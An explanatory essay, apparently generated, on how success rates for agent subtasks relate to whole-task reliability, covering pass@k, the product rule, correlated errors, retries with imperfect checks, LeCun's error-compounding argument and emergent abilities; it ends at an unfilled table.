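# Whether competence on each subtask predicts reliable performance of the whole task

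## The question and the terms needed to ask it

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter, which it uses over many actions to carry out a task. Researchers who test agents on long tasks often divide each task into parts and score the parts as well as the final result. A model may get each part right in at least one run and still almost never finish the whole task, and AI researchers disagree about what this implies.

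An agent might have to find a dataset, clean it, fit a statistical model and write a report. In one run, it picks the wrong dataset but does everything else correctly. In another, it finds the right dataset but deletes a tenth of the rows while cleaning it. In a third, it makes no mistakes until the report, where it gives the wrong sign for the main effect. After a few dozen runs, the agent has done each subtask correctly many times but has produced hardly any correct reports.

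Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*, measured something close to this with their own research agent. Each of 40 tasks required a complete machine-learning study, from getting the data and implementing a method and its rivals to running the experiments, analysing them and writing them up. A separate language model checked the output against a list of 8 to 17 required items per task. The agent met 416 of the 507 items (82%) but met every item in only 4 of the 40 tasks. Among the earlier agents tested in *AstaBench* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, the best averaged about 70% of the items, and Li and colleagues put the best rate of full completion at about 3%. Part of the gap between items met and tasks completed arises because one failure can cause others. An agent that cannot load a required model also loses the items for that model's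 metrics, statistical comparisons and follow-up tests.

### Three claims of different strength

A model has *partial competence* at a task when it sometimes succeeds at each part but often fails. People infer at least three things from partial competence.

1. *The possibility claim*: the whole task is within the model's reach, so that some run will complete it.
2. *The rate claim*: the success rates of the parts give the success rate of the whole as it stands now, usually by multiplication (the *product rule*).
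3. *The forecast claim*: a sudden rise to reliable completion is near, because the model already has all the pieces.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. A single complete run proves the possibility claim for that task but provides almost no evidence about rates or dates. Qiushi Engine completed four studies, so it can do those four. A high checklist score on any of the other 36 doesn't establish whether it can complete that study, since nobody has yet seen it get all the parts right in one run. A few failures don't refute the possibility claim either, because a model with a true success rate of 20% will fail ten times in a row about one time in nine.

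Testing the rate claim requires running the whole task many times and comparing the success rate with the estimate from the parts. Even a perfect match would describe only one model on one date. The forecast claim concerns later models, or the same model after more training, so testing it requires measurements from more than one point in time. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) make this point about repeated attempts in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, where they write that a model's chance of succeeding at least once in many tries "neither predicts nor bounds" what it can achieve after training. The forecast claim can also hold where the rate claim fails. For example, multiplying the part rates might give half the true success rate for today's model, and the next model might still finish the task nearly every time.

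Which claim matters depends on who is asking. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities, who test whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, for instance, start from the possibility claim, because an attacker who can retry freely may need only one success. They also have to judge whether a little extra training or better tooling would remove the failures they saw. A firm deciding what to delegate needs to know today's success rate, and needs that rate to be high. Epoch AI suggests that real-world tasks often call for 95% or more. The rate required depends on who checks the work. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Forecasters need the third claim, and need it to specify a date.

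### Measuring the parts and the whole

A *subtask* is a part of a task that an evaluator can score separately, also called a step when it belongs to an ordered chain. *Whole-task success* means that one run completed everything the task requires, scored yes or no. This scoring can be very strict. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) covers 507 business tasks with 20 runs each. After each run, a program compares the final state of a database with the expected state, and the run fails if it made even one unwanted extra change.

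The table below gives ten invented runs of the data task. The evaluator judges each part on what the agent had at that point, so an agent can pass the cleaning part even if it cleaned the wrong dataset.

| Run | Right data found | Data cleaned | Model fitted | Report matches results | Parts passed | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 | no |
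| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 | no |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 | no |
| 6 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 | yes |
| 7 | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 | no |
| 8 | yes | no | yes | no | 2 | no |
| 9 | no | yes | no | yes | 2 | no |
| 10 | yes | yes | no | no | 2 | no |
| Total | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 29 of 40 | 2 of 10 |

*Partial credit* is the share of parts passed, whether or not the run succeeded: 29 of 40, or 72.5%. Whole-task success is 20%.

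Partial credit can be calculated in several ways, and the resulting scores can differ widely. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) defines three methods for tasks in which each checkpoint contains several smaller checks. Suppose a run fails the task but passes one of two checks at the first checkpoint and all eight at the second. The strictest method counts only fully passed checkpoints and gives 50%. Averaging the fraction passed at each checkpoint gives 75%, and pooling all ten checks gives 90%.

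A given level of partial credit does not correspond to a fixed level of whole-task success. Qiushi Engine passed 82% of items but completed 10% of tasks. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a test of administrative work in healthcare, Claude Opus 4.6 in one set-up passed 89.7% of subtasks and completed 51.9% of tasks. The two measures can also rank models in opposite orders. On the research requests in *ARE-bench* (2026), Qwen3.8-Max fully completed more requests than GLM-5.3-Flash but passed a smaller average share of the checklist.

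Two other measures describe repeated attempts at the same task. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. Coding benchmarks popularized pass@k, since a programmer with good automatic tests can generate many solutions and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where every customer needs a correct answer.

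Both can be read off the table by counting. Ten runs form 45 different pairs. Of these, 17 contain at least one success, so pass@2 is 17/45, or 38%. Only the pair of runs 1 and 6 contains two, so pass^2 is 1/45, or 2.2%. For n runs with c successes the general estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With k = 1 both give the plain success rate, 20%. With k = 5, pass@5 is 78% and pass^5 is zero. A benchmark with many tasks computes these for each task and then averages.

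Small samples make both estimates unreliable. *AgentWorld* (2026) describes an agent with 8 successes in 10 trials, for which pass@8 is 100% and pass^8 is 2.2%, and interprets the second figure as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. The arithmetic is right, but ten trials are too few to support that interpretation. If the true success rate is 80%, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17%. The estimator is correct on average over many such experiments, but in any one of them it jumps from 2% to 20% to 100% as the number of successes rises from 8 to 9 to 10. Many papers use even less data, often reporting only pass@1 from a single run, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026).

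A "pass" also does not always mean that the agent completed the whole task. *Claw-Eval* (2026) counts a run as passed if it scores at least 0.75, so an agent with a perfect pass^k may have left part of the task undone in every run.

### Isolated and conditional success rates

The 60% in the table's report column includes runs in which the agent was writing up work that had already gone wrong. In runs 1, 5, 6 and 7, the first three parts had all succeeded, and the report was right in two of those four. This 50% is the *conditional success rate*, meaning how often the model succeeds at a part after completing the earlier parts successfully itself.

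Now suppose the evaluator gives the agent the right data, already cleaned, with a correctly fitted model, and asks only for the report. If nine of ten such trials yield correct reports, the *isolated success rate* is 90%. This rate can be higher than the conditional rate because the agent starts with tidy materials, whereas an agent that has already worked for hours has old scripts, discarded drafts and a long history to search through. It can also be lower, if working through the earlier steps teaches the agent something useful or if only the easier cases get as far as the report. Whole-task success depends on the conditional rates, so testing the parts separately does not measure what the rate claim depends on.

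Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, used checkpoints to distinguish between reaching a part of a task and succeeding at it. In one of their computer-security tasks, an agent had to discover a piece of information early and use it much later. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 5 of 15 runs, mostly because it discovered the information in only 6, not because it forgot what it had found. In a larger follow-up, it completed 205 of the 210 runs in which it had found the information. A hint about where to look raised its discovery rate to 95.4%, compared with 65.5% for a dummy message of the same length. The same hint lowered the discovery rate of the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, and for that model discovery no longer reliably predicted completion. The weak part had moved, which makes it harder to forecast the next model's success from the last model's weak points.

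### Why a partly competent model fails

Three different faults can produce the same low score.

A model may make *random slips*, meaning that it has the skill and uses it in most runs but errs in others for no reason that lies in the task. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models on two benchmarks, five times per task, and found that agents able to solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Of the possible faults, slips are the most favourable to the forecast claim. A long task has many points where a model can slip, so a moderate fall in the slip rate can raise whole-task success from near zero to a high level.

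Informed people have differed widely on how quickly the slip rate will fall. In a 2025 interview with the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, Dwarkesh Patel recalled Douglas's earlier view that agents lacked only "extra nines of reliability". Douglas expected agents to do close to a junior engineer's day of software work within about a year. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, told Patel later that year that making agents work would take about a decade. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone would solve reliability. He added that a dependable agent would be "super convincing" even if it were slow and expensive, because he did not expect cost to remain a barrier for long.

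Rabanser and colleagues, including Narayanan, report only small gains in reliability over 24 months of model releases. This supports the slower view less than it may seem to, because one component of their reliability score, outcome consistency, can fall as a model improves. Outcome consistency is highest when a model always succeeds or always fails at a task, and zero when it succeeds half the time. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time therefore loses consistency.

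The second fault is *a skill that is missing in some cases*. The agent might clean every dataset correctly except those that record a missing value as 999, which it gets wrong every time. This fault and slips can produce the same average success rate. For example, a model that always solves five of ten tasks and never solves the other five scores 50%, as does a model that solves each of the ten half the time. Over five attempts per task, the first model's pass@5 and pass^5 are both 50%, while the second model's are about 97% and 3%. Retrying doesn't help the first model. Scores on the tasks it fails will stay flat until a later model acquires the missing skill, and may then jump, but good scores on the other parts don't predict when that will happen.

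Finally, the model may *fail to join the parts*, so that each piece passes its own check but the pieces do not fit together. For example, an agent might clean the data correctly by the stated rules and thereby discard a variable that the report later needs. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* argues that this is normal in large projects. A programmer who finishes one piece of a project understands the problem a little better, but an agent whose memory ends with the subtask loses that understanding. On this view, an agent could score 100% on every part and still be unreliable on the whole task, because progress depends on abilities that no part score measures, such as keeping track of context and learning during the work.

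The essay also quotes the opposite view, from an unpublished forecast: once a model can break down problems, notice its mistakes and plan, it can move quickly to much longer tasks by applying "the same skills over and over". The dispute is over whether joining subtasks is one general skill or a different one at each scale. The essay draws on two of its author's software projects, an early version of Google Docs that three people built in about four months and a system that took roughly 100 person-years, and reports that the habits that worked for the first would have been inadequate for the second. This is good first-hand evidence about human engineers, but it comes from one career, and the same transitions may not be hard for AI systems.

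Repeated runs on each task help to separate slips from missing skills, and a conditional rate well below the isolated rate is a sign of trouble joining subtasks. A benchmark average provides neither kind of evidence. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent completed 26.5% of research subtasks on average and beat the existing baseline on the main subtask in one of 15 runs. That success rules out a missing skill for that task. The other 14 runs could have failed because of slips, missing skills or trouble joining subtasks.

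## What subtask success rates imply in theory

Suppose that a task has n steps, that all of them must succeed, and that a model succeeds at each with probability p. If the outcome of one step has no bearing on any other, the model gets the first two steps right with probability p × p, the first three with probability p × p × p, and the whole task with probability

$$P = p^n.$$

When the steps have different success rates, P is the product of those rates, $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n$. The product rule holds only if the steps are independent, as just described, and the model never repairs a mistake, so that one failed step means a failed run. The table below applies the rule to a task of twenty steps.

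| Success rate per step | Whole-task success, 20 steps | Length at which success drops below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | 4 steps |
| 90% | 12% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 36% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 69 steps |

The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), which shows that success falls to a level s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps.

A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes about one in 87 twenty-step runs. A model can therefore do every part fairly well, lack no necessary skill, and have no trouble joining the parts, yet almost never finish the whole task, solely because the chance of failure compounds across steps.

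The blog post *How to reason about agent performance* turns the rule round and asks how good each step must be. A success rate of R on N steps requires a step rate of at least $R^{1/N}$. For 90% success on a hundred steps, this comes to 99.89%, or about one error in 950 steps. (The post gives 99.98%, which looks like a slip, since a model that good would complete 98% of such tasks.)

Taking logarithms gives ln P = n ln p, so a small relative change in p produces a relative change in P that is n times as large:

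$$\frac{dP}{P} = n\,\frac{dp}{p}.$$

With twenty steps, a 1% relative gain in p, from 90% to 90.9%, raises P from 12.2% to 14.8%. That is a relative gain of 22%, slightly more than 20% because the gains compound.

Errors in measuring step success rates also compound, so step scores of ordinary precision would leave whole-task success quite uncertain even if the product rule were exactly right. If an evaluator tries a step 100 times and it succeeds 95 times, the standard error is about two percentage points. Over twenty steps, a step rate of 93% gives 23% whole-task success, and a step rate of 97% gives 54%.

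### Whether long tasks become reliable suddenly

This sensitivity is the main theoretical support for the forecast claim. If many steps turn a small gain in p into a large gain on the whole task, a model that is nearly good enough at each step may be close to a jump in performance, depending on how p changes over time.

If the per-step success rate p rises by the same number of percentage points every year, success on longer tasks rises more steeply. A five-step task goes from 10% to 90% success as p rises by 35 points, while a hundred-step task does so as p rises by only 2.2 points.

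But steady growth in percentage points is an odd assumption near 100%. Going from 88% to 89% removes one error in twelve, while going from 98% to 99% removes half of all errors. A forecaster who allows the same time for both assumes that the model removes a much larger share of its remaining errors in a given time as it improves, and that assumption produces the sudden jump.

Suppose instead that the error rate, ε = 1 − p, halves at a steady pace. When n is large and ε is small, P is close to exp(−nε), so each halving of ε replaces P with its square root. Starting from one success in 10,000 runs, whole-task success goes to 1%, then 10%, 32%, 56%, 75%, 87% and 93%. The number of halvings between 10% and 90% is

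$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln 0.9}\right) \approx 4.45,$$

which does not depend on n. The exact figures for short tasks are slightly lower.

| Steps | p for 10% success | p for 90% success | Rise in p, in points | Halvings of the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 80 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 63.1% | 97.9% | 34.8 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 89.1% | 99.47% | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 97.7% | 99.89% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
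| 1,000 | 99.77% | 99.989% | 0.22 | 4.4 |

If the error rate per step halves at regular intervals, the success rate on a longer task rises later but just as quickly. A task of 40 steps reaches any given success rate one halving after a task of 20 steps, and a task of 320 steps reaches it four halvings after the 20-step task.

Sinha and colleagues also work through the process in reverse, calculating the step accuracy a model needs to complete a task of a given length half the time. For lengths of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps, the accuracies are 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. Each doubling in length requires a smaller gain in accuracy, from 21 percentage points for the first to 2 for the last. Progress on a benchmark of short questions could therefore slow while the length of task a model can complete keeps doubling at a constant rate.

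How long the rise takes depends on how quickly step errors halve. METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, rated the length of software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and found that the length leading models complete half the time had doubled about every seven months. If step errors halved that often, the rise from 10% to 90% would take about 31 months, or about 18 if they halved every four months. Both estimates assume that working time is proportional to the number of steps and that every step is equally likely to fail, which data on task length can test.

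An 18-month rise in whole-task success can still look like a jump to someone who tests once a year. If the step error rate halves every four months, annual tests might show 1% success, then 56%, then 93%. The evaluators would at first have almost no successes to learn from, even though the step error rate was falling steadily.

Andrej Karpathy's view of reliability leads to similar arithmetic. In the October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy, who led self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, described progress as a "march of nines". A demo that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and each further nine takes the same amount of work. Each nine cuts the error rate tenfold, which is 3.3 halvings, so his claim means that the error rate halves with each fixed amount of work rather than each fixed period of time. Raising whole-task success from 10% to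 90% then takes about 1.3 more nines of step reliability. Karpathy estimated, without much confidence in the count, that Tesla gained two or three nines in about five years. At that pace, the rise would take between two and three and a half years.

Karpathy is concerned with progress beyond 90%. Going from 90% to 99.9% on the whole task takes another two nines, more than the rise from 10% to 90%. A forecaster who expects agents to go quickly from rarely succeeding to usually succeeding can therefore agree with Karpathy that dependable products are years away. Even if each nine takes the same amount of work, the nines need not take equal time, because companies that spend more each year would gain them faster. It is also unclear how well the self-driving case applies to agents. Patel suggested that much of the time in self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which language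 models already supply. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this they supply.

A change of method can also remove many errors at once. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, and asked for running totals. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not complete four additions in one reply. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, completed more than 100. If each addition is a step, that difference equals more than four halvings of the step error rate, about as many as it takes to raise whole-task success from 10% to 90%. The task was artificial and very simple, but the result is a reason not to treat steady halving as a law. The product rule converts step success rates into whole-task rates but does not predict when the step rates will improve.

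### When the steps are not independent

The product rule holds exactly, even when subtasks are not independent, if each success rate is conditional on success at all earlier subtasks. In the invented data task of the previous section, these conditional rates were 8/10, 6/8, 4/6 and 2/4, and their product is the observed 20%. Multiplying the four overall rates from the column totals instead gives 27%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and gives a bound, based on how strongly step errors correlate, on the error from multiplying overall step rates.

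The exact version is hard to use in practice because measuring a step's conditional rate requires runs that got every earlier step right, and such runs are very rare on a hard task. An evaluator who has enough of them to measure the last step can simply count how many completed the whole task.

Step rates alone, with nothing known about dependence, only confine P to a range:

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i - (n-1)\right) \;\le\; P \;\le\; \min_i\, p_i.$$

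If a task has twenty steps and each succeeds in 95% of runs, the whole task could succeed in anywhere from 0 to 95% of runs, depending on how often the failures coincide. The rate is 0 if no two failures occur in the same run, because the failures are then spread over 20 × 5% = 100% of runs. It is 95% if all the failures occur in the same 5% of runs. The product rule gives 36%, which is one value in this range.

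The range of possible success rates for the whole task narrows as the success rate of each step rises. If each of twenty steps succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task can succeed between 80% and 99% of the time. The product rule, which assumes the steps are independent, gives 82%. Independence is close to the most pessimistic assumption possible when step success rates are high.

Dependence at the favourable end arises when something about the run as a whole affects every step. Suppose an agent reads its instructions correctly in 95% of runs and then does everything right, and misreads them in the other 5% and does everything wrong. Each step has a success rate of 95%, and so does the whole task. In a milder case, the agent succeeds at 99% of steps in four runs out of five and at 79% in the fifth. The average step rate is again 95%, but whole-task success is

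$$0.8 \times 0.99^{20} + 0.2 \times 0.79^{20} \approx 66\%,$$

nearly all of it from the good runs. Whenever some runs are better than others at every step, multiplying average rates gives too low a figure. Dependence can also work the other way. An agent with a fixed budget of actions, for example, may have too few left for the later steps if it takes great care over the early ones.

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests long sequences of linked software operations, found a large gap between predicted and actual success. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of segments when it started each from a prepared state. If segments were independent, that rate would predict about 35% success over twenty segments, but the model passed 72.7% of the full chains. The paper offers two explanations. A model that handles the early segments of a simulated environment tends to handle the later ones too, which would be real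 positive dependence. The benchmark also scored chains more leniently, counting only the final result and the earlier checks that later segments depended on. Because an agent could make a mistake along the way and still pass, the result is strong evidence against multiplying isolated success rates but a poor measure of how dependent the steps were.

Shared factors weaken the case for pessimism about whole-task success, and also the case for expecting it to jump suddenly as step rates improve. In the example of the misread instructions, raising every step rate from 95% to 96% raises whole-task success from 95% to 96%. The gain doesn't compound across the twenty steps because they all depend on whether the agent reads the instructions correctly.

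Mistakes can also cause further mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the record of a model's earlier answers, models that answered directly made more errors afterwards, while models that reasoned first did not. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches this effect in a simple formula, where q is the failure rate after a flawless history and c the strength of the effect:

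$$q_t \approx q\,(1 + c)^{t-1}.$$

The paper does not fit these numbers to data, so q = 1% and c = 0.05 are used here only as an illustration. The failure rate grows to 2.5% by step 20, and multiplying the twenty success rates gives 72%. But earlier errors raise the failure rate only in runs that already contain one. Until the first error, the rate stays at 1% per step, so the chance of a flawless run is 0.99 to the twentieth power, or 82%.

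In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. The paper interprets this as a rising hazard rate, meaning a growing chance of failure at the next step. But the averages include runs that had already gone wrong, and the paper also reports that agents rarely recovered from an error, so those runs could account for some or all of the drop. Length itself can also lower accuracy. Sinha and colleagues found that the smaller models became less accurate by the hundredth turn even when every earlier answer in the record was correct, and that kind of decline does make flawless runs rarer.

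Positively correlated errors appear to raise whole-task success above the product rule, not lower it as *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues. For two steps, the chance that both succeed is the product of their success rates plus their covariance, which is positive when errors go together. If two steps each succeed 90% of the time and always succeed or fail together, both succeed 90% of the time, compared with 81% under independence. The paper's derivation starts from the correct observation that correlation widens the spread in the number of failures per run, but a wider spread means more runs with no failures as well as more runs with many.

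### Recovery and imperfect checks

The product rule also makes every failure final. Many agents can test their work and try again, and this changes the arithmetic more than any plausible improvement in the steps themselves. If a model gets m independent tries at a step and a perfect check picks out a correct one, the step succeeds with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^m.$$

If a step works half the time, allowing five tries raises its success rate to 97%. Twenty such steps all succeed in 53% of runs, compared with about one run in a million when each step gets only one try.

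Few checks are perfect. Suppose the check always accepts correct work but also accepts a fraction f of wrong work, and the agent moves on as soon as something passes. The chance that a single try is wrong and gets caught is r = (1 − p)(1 − f), and the step succeeds with probability $p(1 - r^m)/(1 - r)$. For the same 50% steps and five tries:

| Wrong work that the check accepts | Success per step | Success on 20 steps |
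|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.9% | 53% |
| 1% | 96.1% | 45% |
| 5% | 92.9% | 23% |
| 10% | 89.2% | 10% |
| 20% | 82.5% | 2% |
| 50% | 66.6% | 0.03% |

A check that catches nine errors in ten achieves only a fifth of what a perfect check would. More tries hardly help, because each one is another chance for an error to go undetected. Even with unlimited tries, each step succeeds 91% of the time, and all twenty steps succeed together 15% of the time.

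Rejecting correct work is a less serious fault in a check than accepting wrong work, and much less serious when the agent has time for more tries. If the check never accepts wrong work but rejects a fifth of correct work, five tries give 20% success on the whole task, and ten tries give 89%.

Language models seem to judge their own work too leniently. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) starts from the finding that models reliably fix errors attributed to someone else but miss identical errors in their own output. Habit may be part of the cause, since adding the word "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89.3% in the experiments the paper sets out to explain.

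*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems for missed chances to recover. Claude, a language model, read each run in full and traced the error to its source. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In 31% of runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the faulty state. Having evidence of an error therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will correct it. These figures are a poor guide to how often agents recover, because the sample includes only failures and most runs with a successful repair would have ended as successes.

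Retries also help less when the attempts are not independent. Wang and colleagues judged that the fault in 56 of the 95 runs lay in a plan or policy, so restoring the agent to an earlier point would only have repeated it. Retries don't help when the model lacks the skill, either. The formulas also assume that a failed attempt leaves no changes that make the next one less likely to succeed.

Voting can replace the check when a step has a single right answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves disks between three pegs and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. A fresh call to GPT-4.1-mini handled each move, seeing only the current position, the last move and the general strategy. The system sampled answers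 until one led every other by three votes, and threw out any that were too long or badly formatted. If the correct answer competes with a single wrong one and a lead of k votes decides, the whole task succeeds with probability

$$P = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-n}.$$

A model that errs once in a thousand moves has almost no chance of success without voting. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance of success to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. In the actual run, the system made no errors.

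This clearly demonstrates that a persistent error rate need not limit the length of a task, but the result depended on favourable conditions. The researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps. Errors also had to fall on different moves in different samples, which they mostly did. In two trials on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times, although one move in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting. Voting lowers accuracy on steps where the model is usually wrong. By the same formula, requiring a lead of three votes reduces a step's success rate from 40% to 23%.

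### LeCun's argument about generated text

The best-known use of the product rule in AI is an argument against language models. These models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. In a March 2024 interview, available as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that every token has some chance of taking the model outside the set of reasonable answers. If those errors are independent, the chance of staying inside that set falls exponentially with the length of the answer. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption", but he considered the drift a basic flaw of generating text this way.

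Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and notes that it requires a constant error rate, independent errors, and no recovery after an error. With a 1% error rate per token, half of all outputs would contain an error after about 70 tokens, roughly a short paragraph. At 0.1%, it would take about 700 tokens.

The requirement that errors be final is the easiest to dispute. *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, a LessWrong forum discussion, includes the reply that a language model reasoning in text can correct a wrong answer it has already written. The chance of a wrong result can therefore fall as well as rise within one answer, which LeCun's model does not allow. This refutes the claim that errors can only accumulate, but it doesn't show that corrections keep pace with new errors over very long outputs.

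Miranda's alternative makes that question measurable. A model is either on track or off it, leaving the track with probability ε at each step and returning with probability r. Over a long output, the chance of being on track settles at

$$\frac{r}{r + \varepsilon}$$

instead of falling to zero. With ε = 1% and r = 10%, it settles at 91% however long the output becomes. Being on track at the end counts as success only if the detour did no lasting damage, which is more plausible for a mathematical proof than for an agent that sends emails. Miranda proposes comparing the two models on real data but reports no results.

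Another reply is that tokens don't all matter equally. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) separates a small number of key tokens, such as factual claims and logical turns, from the rest, which are easy to predict from grammar and context. It cites an estimate that about 9% of tokens depend strongly on distant context. If every token in a 1,000-token answer has a 1% chance of error, 0.004% of answers will be free of errors. If only 90 key tokens carry that risk, 40% will be.

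That slows the decline, but success still falls exponentially with length as long as key tokens make up a fixed share of the text. Arbuzov and colleagues also suggest that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, or stops growing. This would end the exponential decline, but the 9% estimate doesn't support their suggestion, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured the quantities in their model together on one benchmark.

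Much of the dispute is about the size of the error rate. In the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. If it corrected none of its errors, the product rule implies about one error per 10,000 additions. LeCun's formula is consistent with that rate and still predicts failure at some far greater length, but the formula alone gives no reason to think that useful tasks are that long. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists as an open problem whether any general theory predicts reliability on long tasks.

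### Bottleneck steps

The average success rate per step can be badly misleading if a few steps carry most of the risk. Suppose nineteen steps succeed 99.9% of the time and one succeeds 5% of the time. The average is 95.2%, which gives 37% when raised to the twentieth power, but the product of the actual rates is 4.9%. The average raised to the power n is never lower than the product of the n separate rates, so any error is an overestimate. *How to reason about agent performance* warns about this and advises comparing the required step rate with the rate on the hardest subtask.

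The weak step in this example is a *bottleneck step*, one with a success rate so low that it almost entirely determines the success rate of the whole task. Perfecting the other nineteen steps would raise whole-task success only from 4.9% to 5%, while raising the bottleneck's success rate from 5% to 90% would raise it to 88%.

A bottleneck can also cause a sudden jump in whole-task success, without any compounding. Whole-task success rises almost one percentage point for each point gained on the bottleneck subtask, so it jumps if a new model suddenly acquires the missing skill and rises gradually if the skill improves slowly.

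Evaluators often know least about the step that matters most. If a model fails a step ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, because a model with that rate fails ten times in a row 5% of the time:

$$(1 - p)^{10} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.26.$$

The 26% success rate is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, and the true rate may be zero. With five independent tries and a perfect check, a step with a 26% rate succeeds 78% of the time, which would bring the success rate of the whole twenty-step task to about 76%. If the step's true rate is zero, the whole task always fails. Bringing the upper limit down to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row.

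## Scaling studies of parts and wholes

Repeated failures don't show whether a model is close to succeeding. AI researchers ran into this problem in the early 2020s, when they trained language models in families (one design at several sizes) and plotted test scores against size. On some tests, every model but the largest scored zero or did no better than guessing, and the largest did much better. Researchers disagreed about whether the largest models had suddenly gained an ability or the whole family had been improving at parts of the task that the tests did not score.

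### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they collected dozens of examples. On a test of short sums, such as adding two three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did clearly better.

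According to Wei and colleagues, nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models. Flat scores can mislead, as in their example of Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which kept the same basic design, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

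Wei and colleagues also raised the main objection to their own examples. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, a model can improve at parts of the answer for a long time before its score rises. To check for this, they measured the *loss* on six tasks. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the correct text, so it can improve while the model's answers are still wrong. It did improve among small models whose accuracy was close to chance. They nevertheless considered the objection incomplete, because some jumps occurred on classification tasks, where the answer has no parts to score, and because the loss did not let them predict how large a model had to be before its accuracy rose.

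### One answer, five digits

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, developed the objection into a mathematical model. Suppose the loss on each token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows. The chance of getting one token right is then

$$p(N) = \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right),$$

where c and α are constants and α is negative. If an answer has L tokens and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is $p^L$, which is the product rule with tokens as steps. The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which falls in proportion to the error rate on each token.

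The correct answer to 7,485 + 6,218 is 13,703. If each digit is one token, a model that answers 13,803 gets four of the five tokens right but scores zero on exact match. The table below applies the formulas to the four sizes of GPT-3 that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. Its loss figures are invented, on the assumption that the smallest model gets each digit right 20% of the time and that the loss halves with every tenfold increase in size.

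| Parameters | Each digit right | Wrong digits per answer | All five digits right |
|---|---|---|---|
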